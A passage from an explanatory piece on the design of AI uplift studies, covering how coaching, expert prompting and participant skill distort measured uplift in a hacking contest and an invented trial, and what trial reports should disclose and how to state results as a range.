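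In the hacking contest Tang and colleagues studied, the best AI agent would have come second among the human teams. They argue that poor prompts and missing context held people back more than the models' reasoning did. Contestants with high AI expertise succeeded at 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with low expertise. This is some of the most direct evidence that skill with AI matters in hacking, but it probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people had already solved with AI, so the experts also had more practice at security challenges. The agents also had different tools from the contestants' chat assistant, so better prompting may explain only part of the agents' lead.

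### How coaching inflates a result

A coach can raise the AI arm's success rate without making the model any more useful. This happened in the same contest, although the coaches were helping an agent instead of a novice. After the best agent had failed five challenges, its developers ran it on those five again and stepped in when it got stuck. It solved two of them, which raised its score from 4,900 to 5,700 points and would have put it first.

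In one of those challenges, the agent kept trying to open a program that needed a screen, which its computer didn't have. An experienced person told it to study the program's code instead, gave it a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the code, which led it to the missing piece. Tang and colleagues call this help lightweight, but each intervention relied on knowing what mattered. Some of the improvement may also have come from having another try. The agent had up to three attempts at each challenge before getting help, and the developers didn't report giving it a fourth without help.

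Hints can be hard to notice because they often sound like encouragement. If a coach asks "have you looked at the label on that bottle?", the participant learns that the label matters. This is domain leakage during the task, and it's worse than leakage from a tutorial because the coach can see where the participant is stuck.

Expert-written prompts put the coach's knowledge into the question. If bacteria grow but don't glow, a novice might ask the model what went wrong, while an expert might ask whether the plate contains the sugar that switches on the gene for glowing. The model can give an excellent answer to the expert's question, but the expert did most of the diagnosis by thinking to ask it.

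Correcting errors has a surprisingly large effect on long tasks. Suppose the glowing bacteria take five steps, and a practised user has a 78.6% chance of getting each one right. A coach who catches just under a third of the mistakes raises that to 85.2%. The chances of finishing are:

- Without a coach: 0.786⁵ = 30%
- With a coach: 0.852⁵ = 45%

So a coach who misses most mistakes could still account for the whole difference between the motivated actor and the coached group.

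Designers can measure how much of the result comes from the coach by coaching the control arm too. If coached controls succeed 22% of the time, the uplift falls from 35 points to 45 − 22 = 23. The other 12 points came from help that people could have used without a model. This works only if the coaches help both arms equally, which doesn't seem to have happened in the Los Alamos pilot.

When a trial has no coached controls, a log of the coaching can still help reviewers judge the result, because not all coaching inflates it. People who had run uplift studies told McCaslin and colleagues that participants sometimes overuse AI and forget that they can also search the internet. A motivated actor would probably realize this without being reminded. Reviewers could separate reminders to search from help that required knowledge of the task. Suppose 18 of the 45 successful participants received the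 second kind. If all 18 would have failed without it, the success rate would have been 27% and the uplift 17 points. If all 18 would have succeeded anyway, the uplift is still 35 points. The true uplift is probably between these two figures.

### What a report should disclose

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that reports on uplift studies state what AI training participants received, their previous experience with AI, which models they could use, whether safeguards were on, and any extra tools. A reader who wants to estimate the errors described above needs a little more:

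| What to disclose | What it helps a reader judge |
|---|---|
| The target user, including their skill with AI | Which way the result is likely to be wrong |
| Participants' previous AI experience in each arm, and how staff measured it | How close the participants were to that user |
| The length, content and timing of onboarding, and which arms received it | Whether lessons could have leaked hints to one arm |
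| Proficiency scores, the pass mark and how many people failed | Whether the training worked, and whom the result leaves out |
| Exact models and tools, including whether participants used agents | Whether a newer tool would change the result |
| Who helped during the task, what they knew, and how often they helped each arm | How much coaching inflated the result |
| The model's score alone, for tasks it can do without a person | How much capability participants left unused |

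*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends sharing all study materials, including instructions and AI prompts, which would cover the tutorial.

### Stating a range instead of one number

The same guidelines provide a template sentence for results. It includes the population and task, the kind of AI access, the effect size with its interval, the comparison group and the period, followed by a statement that claims beyond this scope require more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes further than the trial can support.

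For a decision about motivated actors, the report should add a range for people who are more skilled than the participants. Suppose the invented trial had a tutorial group, a coached group and a control group of 100 people each. Its report could state:

> Among novices who took a four-hour tutorial, access to the model raised the success rate at the task over ten afternoons from 10% with internet access alone to 22%, an uplift of 12 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 22). For someone with months of practice, we estimate an uplift of 12 to 35 points. For the lower figure, we assume this person would gain at least as much as our participants did. The upper figure comes from a group our staff coached.

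The range of 12 to 35 points reflects uncertainty about skill, whereas the confidence interval of 2 to 22 reflects chance. The midpoint of the 12 to 35 range isn't a best guess. Allowing for chance at both ends would widen that range to about 2 to 46 points. A larger trial would narrow it back towards 12 to 35, but to narrow it further, the institute would need to test people who already have months of practice.

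Many trials have no coached group, so they can't provide an upper figure. Their reports should give the measured uplift, explain why a motivated actor might get more, and say that the trial doesn't show how much more. If there is a real chance that practice makes people trust bad advice, or that hints leaked to the AI arm, the measured uplift isn't a safe lower figure either.
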